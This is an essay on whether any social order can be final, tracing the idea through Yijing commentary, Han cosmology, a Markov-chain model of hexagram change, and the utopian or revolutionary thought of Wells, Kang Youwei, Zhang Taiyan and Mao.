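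The Yijing closes with this hexagram because "the succession of events cannot come to an end", according to the Chinese Text Project's translation of the *Xu Gua*, the Sequence commentary. In a note reprinted in *64. Wei Zi [Before Completion]* (Morales, 2018), Legge mentions readers who would have preferred the book to end at hexagram 63, with human affairs in good order. He replies that such an ending would not suit a book of change, which contains "no idea of a perfect and abiding state".

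This claim that no state is final is more explicit here than in the early Buddhist discourses or the fragments of Heraclitus. (Mao Zedong later extended a similar claim to communism.) The Sequence commentary applies it to bad conditions as well as good ones. About a dozen of its transitions depend on the remark that things can't stay as they are. Free movement gives way to obstruction, but obstruction gives way to fellowship, and neither decay nor division can last forever. If the commentary implies that a good government will end, it implies that bad ones will too.

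The argument is weak, however. Some transitions have a plausible cause, such as people quarrelling over food and drink, or becoming careless in easy times and suffering losses. But hexagram 63 gives way to 64 only because of the general rule that nothing comes to an end, which a believer in a permanent order would dispute. The commentator was also explaining an existing sequence, so he needed some reason for 64 to follow 63, whether or not he had a good one.

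A structural argument is no better. Taking lines two to four of hexagram 63 as a lower trigram and lines three to five as an upper one produces hexagram 64, and doing the same to 64 produces 63. Online Clarity describes each as hidden inside the other. But the same thing happens with any alternating pattern when its ends are trimmed, so it isn't evidence about kingdoms.

### Hexagram 32 and how things last

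Hexagram 32, Heng, means "duration". According to the Tuan, in Chinese Text Project's *Heng*, heaven and earth last because they never stop operating, and when a movement ends, it begins again. The sun and moon keep shining by following their courses. The seasons keep producing things because they change, and each season returns after it ends.

Heng, the hexagram that stands for duration, has only two of its six lines in their proper places, although every line has a partner of the opposite kind. Hexagram 63 has all six lines in place, yet it comes with a warning about disorder. Proper placement therefore doesn't seem to be what makes an order last. But the response between paired lines can't be what distinguishes Heng either, because the lines of 63 and 64 also have opposite partners.

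The line statements are more useful to a founder. In the first, someone deeply desires long continuance, and the result is bad "even with firm correctness". The commentary blames him for seeking it so deeply at the start. In the top line, someone excites himself to long continuance, and that also ends badly. Carolina's Proprietors, who declared their constitution inviolable for ever before it had worked for a decade, are a fair example. But the third line condemns people who fail to maintain their virtue, so the advice isn't simply to be flexible.

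According to the fifth line, which reflects the household roles of the time, unchanging virtue is fortunate in a wife but unfortunate in a husband, because he has to decide what is right. Without the assumption about the sexes, this is a sensible point about institutions. People who apply rules should do so consistently, but whoever is responsible for the rules must sometimes change them.

The Sequence commentary then moves from Heng, or duration, to withdrawal, because things "cannot long abide in the same place". This seems to contradict the Tuan, but the two may be describing the world at different levels, with the Sequence describing the passing season and the Tuan the cycle of seasons.

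The Great Commentary also gives a different example of lasting through change. The remark that change with a free course "will continue long" comes in a passage about the legendary sage-kings, who kept the people from growing weary. In Chinese Text Project's *Xi Ci II*, it appears in a list of inventions that includes ploughs, markets, canoes and carts. Houses replaced caves, and written characters replaced the knotted cords earlier governments used for records. In this account, good government survived because rulers kept changing its tools. These changes don't repeat like the seasons, since nobody expects officials to go back to knotted cords. The Yijing therefore contains both cyclical and cumulative change, though its readers have usually paid more attention to the cycles.

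### Three meanings of *yi*

The Chinese word *yi* can mean both "change" and "easy". The *Qian Zuodu*, an Eastern Han text, lists three meanings of the word. *Bianyi* is change in all its variety, *buyi* is constancy, and *yijian* is ease or simplicity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as being at ease with change.

One word can mean both change and constancy because the changes are thought to follow a pattern that stays the same. The encyclopedia combines the three meanings into an argument that people must live with ceaseless change, but can live in peace because change is orderly and they can discern the order.

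The argument has two gaps. Change could follow an order too complicated for anyone to discern. And someone who did discern it might be less peaceful as a result, like a patient who learns the usual course of a disease. Han scholars relied heavily on the assumption that rulers could discern the pattern and act on it.

### How a book of change came to support an eternal empire

The hope of a permanent empire was older than the Han. The king of Qin united China in 221 BCE and became its First Emperor. According to Puett, a historian of early China, he meant his line to rule in a new era that would outlast the cycle of dynasties. But he also wanted the Qin to look like the rightful successor to the Zhou, so he appealed to a theory in which the universe passes through recurring phases, each with its own power. This was an awkward choice because the theory implied that the Qin might be replaced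 in turn, and the dynasty fell after about fifteen years.

The rulers of the Han dynasty (206 BCE–220 CE) took power by force and wanted a better justification for keeping it. Their scholars proposed an empire that would move with the cycle rather than break from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an attempt at an "eternal empire" that would imitate the rhythm of the cosmos and respond to its shifts. The proposal rested on what modern historians call correlative cosmology, the theory that nature and human society are both orderly and mirror each other, so that movement in one brings a response in the other.

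The emperor's job was to connect the two. The Han scholar Dong Zhongshu saw this role in the Chinese character for "king", 王. Its three horizontal strokes represent heaven, humankind and earth, and the vertical stroke is the ruler who joins them. This gave the emperor a cosmic justification for absolute power, but it also required him to act in step with the seasons and the stars.

Han commentators found the traditional order of the Yijing's hexagrams incoherent and devised orders in which the hexagrams change more regularly. Jing Fang (77–37 BCE) arranged all 64 into eight "palaces" of eight. Each palace begins with a doubled trigram, such as Qian, which has six unbroken lines. The lines then change one at a time, from the bottom line up to the fifth. Next, the fourth line changes back, and finally the bottom three change back together. The top line stays the same throughout.

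Another sequence, which Yu Fan (164–233) perfected, has only twelve hexagrams, one for each month. The hexagram for the eleventh month, around the winter solstice, has one unbroken line below five broken ones. Each month another unbroken line replaces a broken one, until all six are unbroken in the fourth month. Broken lines then return from the bottom, one a month, until all six are broken in the tenth month and the series starts again. Unlike the traditional sequence, this one has no awkward last hexagram to explain, and it includes neither "already complete" nor "not yet complete".

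The full set of 64 was harder to fit to a calendar, since 64 isn't divisible by twelve. The commentators gave eight months four hexagrams each and the other four months eight each.

They also needed to apply the book to events that no calendar predicts. A reader who didn't like one hexagram could consult its opposite, or the figures before and after it in the monthly series. He could also build a new hexagram from the inner lines, or exchange two lines. Exchanging the second and fifth lines of hexagram 11, "peace", produces hexagram 63. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this flexibility helped in adapting policy across a huge empire while keeping up an appearance of unity. But it also made the system nearly impossible to refute. If almost any hexagram can lead to almost any other, a commentator can find one to match whatever has happened, and an emperor can learn very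 little from the book about what will happen next.

Han scholars still had a better case for permanence than Baka did, because they didn't claim that the empire would never change. They argued, in effect, that the cycle of the seasons never ends, so an empire that keeps to the cycle can also go on. Their argument applies Heng's account of duration to a state.

The argument fails because the seasons come whether or not officials have the right calendar, while an empire that depends on its rulers' reading of the cosmos suffers from their mistakes. Imitating a cycle also doesn't guarantee the empire's place in it. Individual plants follow the seasons too, and most of them die while the seasons continue. The cosmic cycle could just as easily continue with a different dynasty.

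Some people at the Han court had already begun to worry about this. Emperor Ai (r. 7–1 BCE) tried to renew Heaven's mandate. Cao (曹, 2025) explains that confidence in this kind of self-reform collapsed when the emperor's illness didn't improve. He died suddenly without an heir, and the Wang clan took control. Wang Mang then copied the measures of the failed renewal and used the theory of successive cosmic powers, which had justified the Han, to make his own success look inevitable. He founded a new dynasty in 9 CE.

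The Han returned in 25 CE under another branch of the family and lasted until 220. Whether this counts as one order or two depends on how we describe the order, as with South Korea's six republics. Four centuries with one interruption is impressive by most standards, but it falls short of the permanence expected of an eternal empire.

### After the fall

Yu Fan outlived the Han dynasty by thirteen years. Its fall made his kind of cosmology much less attractive to the next generation of readers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the fall revealed the theory's basic problem, which is that human beings can neither fully discern the cosmic pattern nor fully apply it to their affairs. That conclusion may be too hasty, since a loyal Han cosmologist could reply that the pattern was sound and the last emperors had misread it. But he would then be conceding that an empire can't count on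 its rulers to read the pattern correctly, and so giving up the promise of permanence.

Wang Bi was born in 226, into a China that had split into three kingdoms, and died at 23. His commentary treats each hexagram as a separate situation, with its six lines as six players or six possible responses, so the order of the hexagrams no longer matters much. Readers can turn to whichever one bears on their problem, and even an unfavorable one leaves them something to do. In hexagram 41, "diminution", the powerful take advantage of the weak, but Wang Bi thinks good fortune will come if someone finds a way to benefit the public.

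This approach also weakens the Sequence commentary's argument. If the sequence of the hexagrams isn't important, the fact that 64 follows 63 is no reason to expect disorder after success. The warning in the judgment on 63 still stands, but as advice that people in that situation may be able to follow. Nobody can secure an order by finding its place in a cosmic sequence either, because it has no such place.

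Wang Bi did keep one thing constant, non-being, which he took the unused stalk in yarrow divination to represent. The procedure starts with 50 stalks, but the diviner sets one aside and uses only 49. In his reading, the unused stalk plays no part in the counting but makes it possible. The one and the 49 depend on each other, so neither is of much use as a model for an order that sustains itself.

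His commentary became the standard one, and civil service candidates had to know it under the Tang and Song dynasties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets this as a consensus that officials should solve the country's pressing problems rather than try to build an empire on a cosmic rhythm. However, texts can also stay on an examination syllabus for more mundane reasons.

Zhu Xi (1130–1200), the most influential Confucian of the later empire, argued that the Yijing was a divination manual and that both earlier schools had lost sight of this. He considered the Ten Wings only supplementary. He regarded consulting the book as a kind of moral training, in which a person faces an uncertain situation and examines their own motives.

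This changed how Zhu Xi read hexagrams 49 and 50. Commentators had long taken them as two stages of a revolution, in which "radical change" overthrows a tyrant and "the cauldron" then restores order. Zhu Xi separated them. In his reading, the remorse mentioned in the oracle for hexagram 49 disappears only if the person asking acts well. Others took the hexagram's fourth line to describe a leader ready to act, but he read it as a warning against rushing into drastic change.

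Another version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry calls the three approaches cosmological, rational humanistic and divinatory. The main version judges Zhu Xi's the most honest, because he faces uncertainty without explaining it away. That seems right about the fear of an unknown future, but his approach lacks the theories of how orders hold together that Wang Bi and the Han scholars offered. A person who follows Zhu Xi may become wiser about a decision without learning anything about how long the government will last. The Ming and Qing emperors evidently found this acceptable, since they promoted his interpretation.

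### A modern illustration: repeating the changes

We can use the yarrow-stalk method to work out what would happen if the hexagrams kept changing. This is a modern illustration, not one the commentators proposed. Diviners normally apply the changes once and then interpret the result.

To produce a line, the diviner divides 49 stalks into two heaps, takes one stalk from a heap, counts both heaps off in fours and sets aside the remainders. The diviner then does the same twice more with the stalks that are left. Each round scores 2 or 3, and the total determines the line. In the first round, three of the four possible pairs of remainders score 3, so if these are equally likely the chance of a 3 is 3/4. In each later round it is 1/2. A total of 9 needs three 3s, so its chance is 3/4 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 3/16. The same method gives the other totals:

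| Total | Kind of line | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | broken, changing | 1/16 |
| 7 | unbroken, stable | 5/16 |
| 8 | broken, stable | 7/16 |
| 9 | unbroken, changing | 3/16 |

These match the odds in *Probability and the Yi Jing*, from OTO USA, the American branch of an occult order. Half of all lines are broken and half are unbroken. One in eight broken lines changes, compared with three in eight unbroken lines.

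If we start with hexagram 63, "already complete", and repeatedly apply these chances to every line, then at each step a broken line becomes unbroken with chance 1/8, and an unbroken line becomes broken with chance 3/8. Hexagram 63 has three lines of each kind, so the chance that it stays the same after one step is (7/8)³ × (5/8)³, or about 16 per cent. The chance that all six lines change, producing hexagram 64, is only about 1 in 9,700. Usually some lines change and others don't, which produces a hexagram in between the two.

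In the long run each line is broken three-quarters of the time, because at that proportion as many lines change from unbroken to broken as the reverse. Hexagram 63 therefore appears (3/4)³ × (1/4)³ of the time, or about 0.66 per cent, which is once every 152 steps on average. The starting point soon stops mattering. If a line begins with chance *p* of being unbroken, its chance after *t* steps is 1/4 + (*p* − 1/4)/2ᵗ, so any difference from the long-run figure halves with each step.

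Hexagram 32, "duration", also has three lines of each kind, so in this model it is exactly as short-lived as hexagram 63, "already complete". The hexagram with six broken lines appears almost 18 per cent of the time, and the one with six unbroken lines appears once in 4,096 steps on average. These differences come from using stalks. With the usual coin method, broken and unbroken lines both have a 1/4 chance of changing, so every hexagram is equally common and hexagram 63 returns every 64 steps on average.

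Under either method, the hexagrams never stop changing, but their long-run frequencies stay the same, much as a gas in equilibrium has a steady pressure while its molecules keep moving. The model therefore has both *bianyi* (change) in the sequence of hexagrams and *buyi* (constancy) in their frequencies. For someone who cared only about the frequencies, the order would be permanent.

The result doesn't depend on these particular odds. A process like this is called a Markov chain, in which the chances for the next step depend only on the present state. *Markov chains applied to Parrondo's paradox (2023)* defines such a chain as irreducible if it can get from any state to any other in one or more moves. If an irreducible chain has finitely many states and fixed odds, it will almost certainly return to every state again and again, so none of them is final. Over the long run, it also spends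 a fixed share of its time in each state. *Juggling probabilities* uses these shares to study a juggler who makes random throws.

A single absorbing state breaks the rule. Suppose that the lines stop changing once hexagram 63 appears, and that everything else stays the same. Hexagram 63 is hardest to reach from hexagram 64, and even from there the chance is about 1 in 9,700 at each step. The process therefore reaches hexagram 63 eventually, with probability 1, and no other hexagram appears again.

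Until that happened, an observer couldn't tell the difference, because the hexagrams would change with the same odds as before. The observer might reasonably conclude that they always would. This is a serious problem for the Sequence commentary, and for anyone else who infers from a long history of change that no condition is final. The dynasties that fell were states with a way out, but their fall doesn't show that every possible state has one.

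The other assumptions matter too. If the odds aren't fixed and hexagram 63 becomes more stable the longer it stands, it might last forever without strictly being absorbing. If there are infinitely many states, the process might keep changing without ever returning to an earlier one, so there would be no final state and no cycle. The inventions in the Great Commentary look more like this second case, since people who build houses and keep improving them may never return to an earlier stage.

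### Remembering danger while secure

The Yijing's practical advice doesn't depend on any of this. In the Great Commentary, the Master, traditionally identified as Confucius, advises the superior man not to forget danger when he is safe, ruin when he is secure, or disorder when all is in order. He quotes an older line in which a ruler keeps asking, "Shall I perish?" and so becomes as firm as if he were bound to mulberry trees.

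This is a version of the practical claim, but its purpose is almost the opposite of the Buddhist version's. King Mahāsudassana told his queen to let go of his cities because they would not last, whereas the Great Commentary tells a ruler to remember that his state may not last so that he can keep it. It promises that he will be safe and his state can be preserved.

The advice could be good even if the claim of no final state is false, because a ruler who prepares for disorder may prevent it. It could also be good if the claim is true, because delaying collapse is worthwhile. If precautions cut a state's yearly chance of collapse from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, for example, its expected lifetime doubles from 50 years to 100. As with the risk of a bad king, however, the state could last forever only if its yearly chance of collapse kept shrinking, and the passage doesn't explain how vigilance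 would achieve that.

The Great Commentary also gives no evidence for this promise. It doesn't compare rulers who remembered danger with rulers who forgot it, and a dynasty's survivors will tend to credit their own foresight. The commentary was part of the canon from 125 BCE, so Han officials could read this advice for more than three centuries before the dynasty fell. They may have ignored it, or followed it and still failed to save the dynasty.

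The advice can also do harm, because a ruler who constantly expects ruin can see it in every critic and rival, and then do more damage than the dangers he was guarding against. The advice leaves open which dangers deserve attention, and how much. It works best as a correction for people who have just succeeded, like those in hexagram 63, because they are the most likely to mistake a good condition for a permanent one.

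The last line statement in the book, at the top of hexagram 64, describes someone who is full of confidence and sits drinking wine. There is no error in this unless he carries on until, like the fox, he gets his head wet.

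## Three modern attacks on a finished society: Wells, Zhang Taiyan and Mao

By 1900, most of the political orders that people hoped would last forever, such as socialist commonwealths and world governments, had not yet been built. Many people believed that progress would bring one about more or less by itself. H. G. Wells, the English novelist, objected to such plans by appealing to Heraclitus and Darwin. Zhang Taiyan, a Chinese revolutionary, appealed to Buddhism, and Mao Zedong to Marxist dialectics. All three wanted to overturn the society they lived in, so none was using impermanence as a reason to leave things alone.

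### Wells against the static utopia

In *A Modern Utopia*, Wells (1905) complained that earlier utopias were all "perfect and static States", in which each happy generation was just like the last. He thought a modern utopia must be "not static but kinetic", a stage that leads to further stages. His narrator and a botanist are walking in the Alps when they find themselves on a planet that has the same mountains and oceans as ours but a different history and a single world state.

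Wells had studied comparative anatomy under the biologist T. H. Huxley, and he learned to see a species as a group of slightly different individuals that shades into other species. He came to believe that the same is true of everything, including chairs, so general terms always leave something out. According to Wells, this does no harm when someone orders two eggs for breakfast, but it matters when the aim is exact and universal truth. A designer who plans a society for all time has to sort people and their needs into kinds that never quite fit. Wells therefore accused Plato of turning his back on truth in favour of a "museum of specific ideals", and suggested that Heraclitus "may perhaps be coming to his own".

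Wells's Utopians speak a mixture of many older languages, and every speaker alters it a little. The botanist would probably want Utopia to have a scientific language, as precise as mathematics, but Wells objects that such a language would assume that people had settled logic and classification for ever.

Wells writes, "Nothing endures, nothing is precise and certain." His argument needs only the more modest claim that no set of categories will fit people perfectly and forever. Taken literally, his words are close to the total flux that Plato showed to be useless as an objection to anything. The modest claim is partly about what planners can know, since planners who had misunderstood human nature would need to correct their plans even if it never changed.

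### Whether the samurai can be replaced

Each visitor has a double on the planet, and the narrator's double explains how the world state began. States there used to rise and fall in a regular way. Inventive people, whom Wells calls "poietic", founded a state. Capable but unoriginal people, whom he calls "kinetic", then took it over because they worked better within rules. The state became efficient but lost its power to adapt, and when conditions changed, a revolution or a defeat gave inventive people another chance. (Wells's terms are confusing here, because a kinetic utopia keeps moving and kinetic people tend to make it stop.)

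To escape this cycle, the founders needed a movement that would absorb every existing government and be "rapidly progressive and adaptable, and yet coherent, persistent, powerful, and efficient". Since nobody can organise originality, they tried to provide good conditions for it. A minimum wage guarantees everyone some leisure. Mines and large factories must support research as a condition of their leases, universities compete to sponsor poems and novels, and public endowments keep more than a million people in creative work.

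An order of volunteers called the samurai runs the state. Any healthy adult over 25 can join after passing an examination and agreeing to follow the Rule, which forbids alcohol, tobacco, betting, acting and most kinds of trade. It also requires members to spend at least a week alone in the wilderness every year. A council meets every three years to revise the Rule, and it seems to make real changes. The order once required a professional skill, but this has become a formality. The minimum age has changed, and the members gave up military training about fifty years ago. Committees keep rewriting the Book of the Samurai, the order's anthology of inspiring literature. The double is looking for a better way to deal with criminals, whom the state now isolates on islands.

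The limits on change are less obvious. Samurai hold nearly all responsible offices and are "the only voters". Officials face a jury every three years, but the jurors are samurai too. Between a tenth and half of the legislature must come from outside the order, because the Utopians think a kind of wisdom comes from "sin and laxness". Yet Wells describes no procedure by which everyone else could remove the samurai from power. His world state therefore has something like procedural permanence, since the same order decides any changes to its rules.

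Wells could reply that this order is open to almost anyone. Its membership is growing faster than the population and may eventually include nearly everybody, and then the restriction on voting would hardly matter. But the examination tests for "self-control and submission", and the double admits that it keeps out some people with great but irregular gifts. Candidates must know the order's canon, which schools also teach, and the narrator remarks that this must produce "a sort of uniformity" of thought. A member who deliberately breaks the Rule even once may be out for good. As the order grows, more of the world's people will have passed a test that favours kinetic people, which on Wells's own theory is how states lose the ability to adapt.

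Wells wanted a world state because any smaller utopia would be vulnerable to epidemics, economic rivals and, before long, flying machines. But in his history of states, inventive people regain influence only through revolution or defeat by outsiders. A world state has no outsiders, so if the samurai stagnate, only a revolution could replace them.

At the end of the book, the narrator returns to London, among beggars and omnibuses. He predicts that each generation will have its own version of utopia until the whole world is shaping "the final World State". "Final" is hard to reconcile with an endless series of stages, unless Wells meant that life would keep changing inside a final political framework. The double refuses to accept that humanity will end when the sun grows cold, and one night he tells the stars that they won't escape us. Wells said his world would not be perfect, because it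 would still contain friction, conflict and waste, but he seems to have hoped that it would be permanent.

### Kang Youwei's world without boundaries

Kang Youwei (1858–1927), a Confucian reformer, was designing a world state at about the same time. The title of his *Book of Great Unity* comes from a passage in the *Book of Rites*, an ancient Confucian text, about a past age when everyone shared the world and people cared for more than their own parents and children. Kang moved this golden age into the future, as Chen explains in *The Concept of “Datong” in Chinese Philosophy*. He used a theory from the second century CE that history passes through an Age of Disorder, an Age of Increasing Peace and an Age of Complete Peace.

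Kang starts, as a Buddhist might, with suffering. He sorts it into six kinds, including suffering from natural disasters, from government and from human feelings, and blames most of it on nine boundaries. Six divide people by nation, class, race, sex, family and occupation, and a seventh separates human beings from other animals. The last two are unjust laws and the way suffering produces more suffering. The rest of the book explains how to abolish all nine.

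In the Great Unity, a world government oversees equal districts that govern themselves democratically. There is no private property. Men and women are equal, and marriage is a short contract that couples can renew. Public nurseries, schools, hospitals and homes for the aged take over the work of the family. Confucians admired the family, but Kang thought it made people selfish. Homosexuals may live as they wish, and people eventually stop eating meat. Other parts are ugly, such as Kang's plan to abolish racial boundaries by merging the races, which he expected would make dark-skinned people disappear.

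Kang also thought about how this world might relapse. He wanted to forbid the worship of outstanding individuals because he feared it would bring back rulers and then disorder. He would also ban idleness and competition, but offer honours for new knowledge so that people would keep inventing.

The Great Unity isn't quite a final state either. Chen notes that it has its own ages of disorder, increasing peace and complete peace in the treatment of animals. In the first, people still kill animals for food, in the second they use electrical machines to do it, and in the third they no longer want to. In his commentary on the *Doctrine of the Mean*, Kang divided each age into three, giving nine ages, then eighty-one, and so on without limit. At the end of the *Book of Great Unity*, Kang moves beyond social reform. Once people are free of ordinary suffering, he predicts, they will study how to become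 immortals and then how to become buddhas. After that they will learn to roam the heavens, a subject he left for another book.

So Kang could accept that no condition of the world is final. But he held that each age is better than the one before, and Zhang Taiyan attacked this belief.

### Zhang's argument that evil progresses too

Zhang (1869–1936) had already quarrelled with Kang over whether to establish a constitutional monarchy, as Kang wanted, or overthrow the dynasty. In 1903 Zhang published an open letter against Kang's case for gradual reform. The authorities imprisoned him in Shanghai for three years, and he spent much of that time reading Buddhist philosophy. On his release he went to Tokyo to edit *Minbao*, a revolutionary journal, where he published his main essays on progress in 1906 and 1907. He can't have been answering the complete *Book of Great Unity*, because Kang withheld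 it and it appeared only in 1935, after Kang's death. But Kang's theory of the three ages was already well known, and Murthy (2007) points out in *Equalisation as difference* that most Chinese intellectuals at the time supported ideas such as social evolution.

In his 1906 essay, Zhang accepts that evolution happens but denies that it leads to a perfect end. Knowledge may advance in one direction, he says, but good and evil advance together in morals, as do pleasure and pain in material life, each pair as inseparable as a body and its shadow. Gao (2018), in *Two Faces of Evolution*, calls this theory "double evolution" and reads it as an attack on Hegel, the German philosopher who thought history was moving towards a goal.

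War is Zhang's best example. Early humans fought over caves and pasture with fists and clods of earth, so they couldn't kill many people. Once they had formed states and made spears and then guns, a single battle could leave a million dead. Cooperation and ingenuity, which make people better off, also make them more dangerous. Zhang explains this partly through the Buddhist idea that every mind contains seeds of both good and evil, and that experience develops both. He adds that people have a deep urge to think themselves superior to others, which no improvement in living conditions removes.

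His argument about pleasure is similar. A creature with finer senses and more varied desires can enjoy more but can also be hurt in more ways. Someone with property and a reputation can lose them, and worries about losing them.

### Does the evidence support him?

Within forty years of Zhang's essay, two world wars had killed more people than any earlier wars, with weapons he could hardly have imagined. The chemist Fritz Haber's method of taking nitrogen from the air, which he demonstrated in 1909, fits Zhang's argument even more closely. Fertiliser made this way now helps feed about half of humanity, but the same process also supplied Germany with explosives during the First World War.

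Other evidence is much less favourable to Zhang's theory. Before modern medicine, a third or more of children typically died before the age of five, and worldwide fewer than one in twenty do now. It is hard to find an evil that grew to match this improvement. Eradicating smallpox did not require another disease to become worse. Zhang's defenders could point to nuclear weapons or factory farming, which are serious evils, but no evidence could refute the theory if any evil can count as the counterpart of any good.

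Research on happiness doesn't support Zhang's claim that pleasure and pain both increase. The economist Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that Americans had not become happier as their incomes rose after the Second World War. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed his general conclusion in 2008, finding that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives and that satisfaction tends to rise with economic growth. Even if Easterlin was right that happiness stayed level, that would not show that pleasure and pain had both increased.

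The theory can be read in two ways. In the first, people's *ability* to do harm grows along with their ability to do good, which is plausible because the same knowledge often serves both purposes. In the second, *actual* evil and suffering always grow along with good, which the figures on child deaths contradict. Zhang needs the second version to show that a perfected society is impossible, since people with a great capacity for harm might choose not to use it. The first version shows only that a society couldn't become perfect simply by becoming more powerful.

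Even the second version wouldn't make progress pointless. Suppose a society has 100 units of pleasure and 50 of pain, and each grows fourfold. The surplus of pleasure rises from 50 to 200. A utilitarian, who adds up pleasures and subtracts pains, would call this a great improvement, and Kang thought in roughly this way. Zhang didn't accept that one person's enjoyment makes up for another's agony, so the growth in pain was reason enough for him to look for a way out.

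### The five negations

In a 1907 essay, Zhang described that way out as five negations, which abolish government, settlements, humanity, all living things and finally the world.

Zhang would abolish government first because states fight one another and oppress their own people. But he argues that if people then stayed where they were, those in cold and barren places would still invade the fertile ones. He would therefore abolish permanent settlements too. Farmers and workers would keep moving, and people from harsh and mild climates would exchange homes every year so that nobody became attached to one place.

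Zhang thought even this wouldn't last, because human beings had once lived without governments and then invented them, and their descendants would invent them again. He therefore looked forward to a few great teachers who would persuade people to stop having children. But if humanity died out and a single microbe survived, evolution could eventually produce human beings and states again, so every living thing had to achieve release. He thought the world itself would then vanish, because he followed the Yogācāra school of Buddhism, which holds that deluded minds construct the world we experience.

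Zhang's conclusion is extreme, but his reasoning is careful. At each stage he asks whether anything left over could bring the evil back, as health officials had to do with smallpox in laboratory freezers. He is looking for an absorbing state, a condition that can't be left once entered, and he sees that a stateless society isn't one because people can leave it by founding a state. This is a good objection to the view that a revolution can end oppression permanently.

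The last stages are much weaker. If the world isn't a product of minds, killing every microbe would leave a planet on which life might start again. Zhang's argument supports universal extinction only for someone who thinks that no amount of good could justify the suffering that comes with it, a view that most people who have had a tolerable life would reject.

Zhang also thought a final state was possible. He denied that a living society could be perfect for ever, but thought suffering could end for ever once nobody was left to suffer. Early Buddhists had offered nirvana to individuals, and Zhang applied the idea to the whole world.

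Zhang didn't expect any of this to happen soon. For the time being, he recommended a republic as the least harmful kind of state. He wanted the government to distribute land equally, set up factories that share profits with their workers, and limit inheritance, and he wanted the public to be able to dismiss its representatives. These ordinary reforms don't depend on the five negations. Zhang later decided that Buddhism, despite its insights, couldn't deal with real social and political problems, according to *Zhang Taiyan on Neo-Confucianism*, and he turned to a new interpretation of the Daoist classics.

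### Mao on what comes after communism

Marx and his followers expected class struggle to end in communism, a society without classes or a state. Mao, who led the Chinese Communist Party to power in 1949, accepted this but denied that history would stop there. At a Party conference in Chengdu in March 1958, he told officials that communism too would have a beginning and an end. He said it would pass through stages, and that people might eventually give it another name.

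Mao returned to the subject on 18 August 1964. In the version printed as *Talk On Questions Of Philosophy* (Mao, 1964), he predicts that communism will last for "thousands and thousands of years" but can't stay the same for millions. He asks whether anyone believes that people could use the same economics for a million years. If so, he says, they would need only one textbook and "dialectics would be dead". He also says that mankind will come to an end and something more advanced will take its place. He doesn't say in this talk that communism will end, as he had in 1958, but he does say that things everywhere emerge, develop and are destroyed. The wording needs some caution because, according to a note to another translation, *Talk on Problems of Philosophy*, Gong Yuzhi took the talk down at Mao's request, and it circulated in an unofficial collection during the Cultural Revolution.

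These predictions rest on the idea that contradiction is universal, meaning that everything contains opposing forces. The struggle between these forces causes gradual changes, which eventually add up to a change in kind. On this view, communist society will also contain opposing forces, so it too will turn into something else.

Both steps in Mao's argument are doubtful. Opposing forces can hold a thing in place, as they do in Heraclitus's bow. Mao also gives no reason to think that small changes under communism would build up instead of cancelling out.

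Endless change doesn't imply endless *important* change, as one of Mao's own examples shows. To show that division never ends, he quotes an old Chinese saying that a stick one foot long, cut in half every day, never shrinks to nothing. After *n* days its length is 1/2ⁿ of a foot, always more than zero. But after ten days it is already less than a thousandth of a foot, so all the later cuts together remove less than that. A society could likewise keep changing for ever in smaller and smaller ways and come as close as anyone likes to a fixed condition. At any reasonable level of description, it would have stopped changing.

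Mao's rhetorical question about a million years is more persuasive than his dialectics. If a society had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of fundamental change each year, its chance of going a million years without any would be about 1 in 22,000. But a believer in a final communism would expect the yearly chance to shrink. The calculation would also apply equally to a society without contradictions.

### Chinese and Marxist sources

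Scholars disagree about where Mao got these ideas. Stuart Schram, who edited English translations of many of Mao's speeches, thought Mao was returning in the 1960s to Chinese habits of thought, in which opposites such as yin and yang alternate without end. Nick Knight put more weight on the Soviet philosophy textbooks that Mao studied and annotated in the 1930s.

Mao's 1964 talk offers some support to each. He approves of the Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi, who drummed on a basin and sang when his wife died, and suggests that funerals should be parties to celebrate "the victory of dialectics". He also cites Engels and Lenin, and credits Zhang Taiyan with knowing that animals had evolved from plants.

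Much of the argument is about the negation of the negation. According to Engels, development often cancels an earlier condition and then recovers it in a higher form. Private property, for example, replaced the common ownership of early societies, and communism will restore common ownership with modern industry. On this view, communism completes the process. Mao denies that the negation of the negation exists and says that each stage affirms one thing and negates another. Schram saw this as a break with Marxism. But Stalin had already left the principle out of his own summary of dialectics in 1938, so Mao could have rejected it without drawing on Daoism.

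Mao's main claim, that communism would not be final, also has a clear Marxist source. Engels wrote in his book on the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach that neither history nor knowledge can reach a perfect conclusion, and that a perfect society exists only in the imagination. He also praised Heraclitus for seeing that everything is in flux. Mao could have found nearly all of his case in Engels. Zhuangzi's influence is easier to see in how cheerfully Mao accepted that communism would not last.

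A Soviet economics textbook treats the transition from capitalism as complete once socialism exists. In his notes on the textbook, included in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, Mao asks whether the transition should also include the change from socialism to communism. If it does, the country is still in transition after the revolution has succeeded, and its leaders have a reason to continue the struggle.

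### Continuous revolution

In January 1958 Mao called for continuous revolution, meaning that one campaign should follow another before people became complacent. This was the spirit of the Great Leap Forward, a drive for rapid industrial growth and collective farming that ended in a famine in which tens of millions died. By the mid-1960s the phrase had come to mean, more specifically, that class struggle would go on throughout socialism, because new capitalists could arise even within the Communist Party. In August 1964 Mao estimated that enemies and their sympathisers held about a third of the power in China.

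Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966. Students who called themselves Red Guards attacked teachers, officials and anyone they suspected of bourgeois sympathies, and Mao encouraged them. Rival factions then fought each other, and the army and new local authorities killed even more people as they restored control. In November 1967 the main official newspapers presented "continuing the revolution under the dictatorship of the proletariat" as Mao's great contribution to Marxism, and the Party wrote the idea into its constitution in 1969. Mao said there would have to be more cultural revolutions in future. Andrew Walder and Yang Su, who studied county histories, estimated in 2003 that between 750,000 and 1.5 million people died in rural China alone.

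The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that belief in a final perfect society is dangerous because no sacrifice seems too great for a happiness that will last forever. If so, giving up the belief ought to make people more careful, but it didn't have that effect on Mao, who had given it up, at least in his talks. Someone who thinks the struggle will end in paradise can at least say when the violence should stop. The theory of continuous revolution had no such end point, so even a quiet year could be taken to mean that the enemy was hiding.

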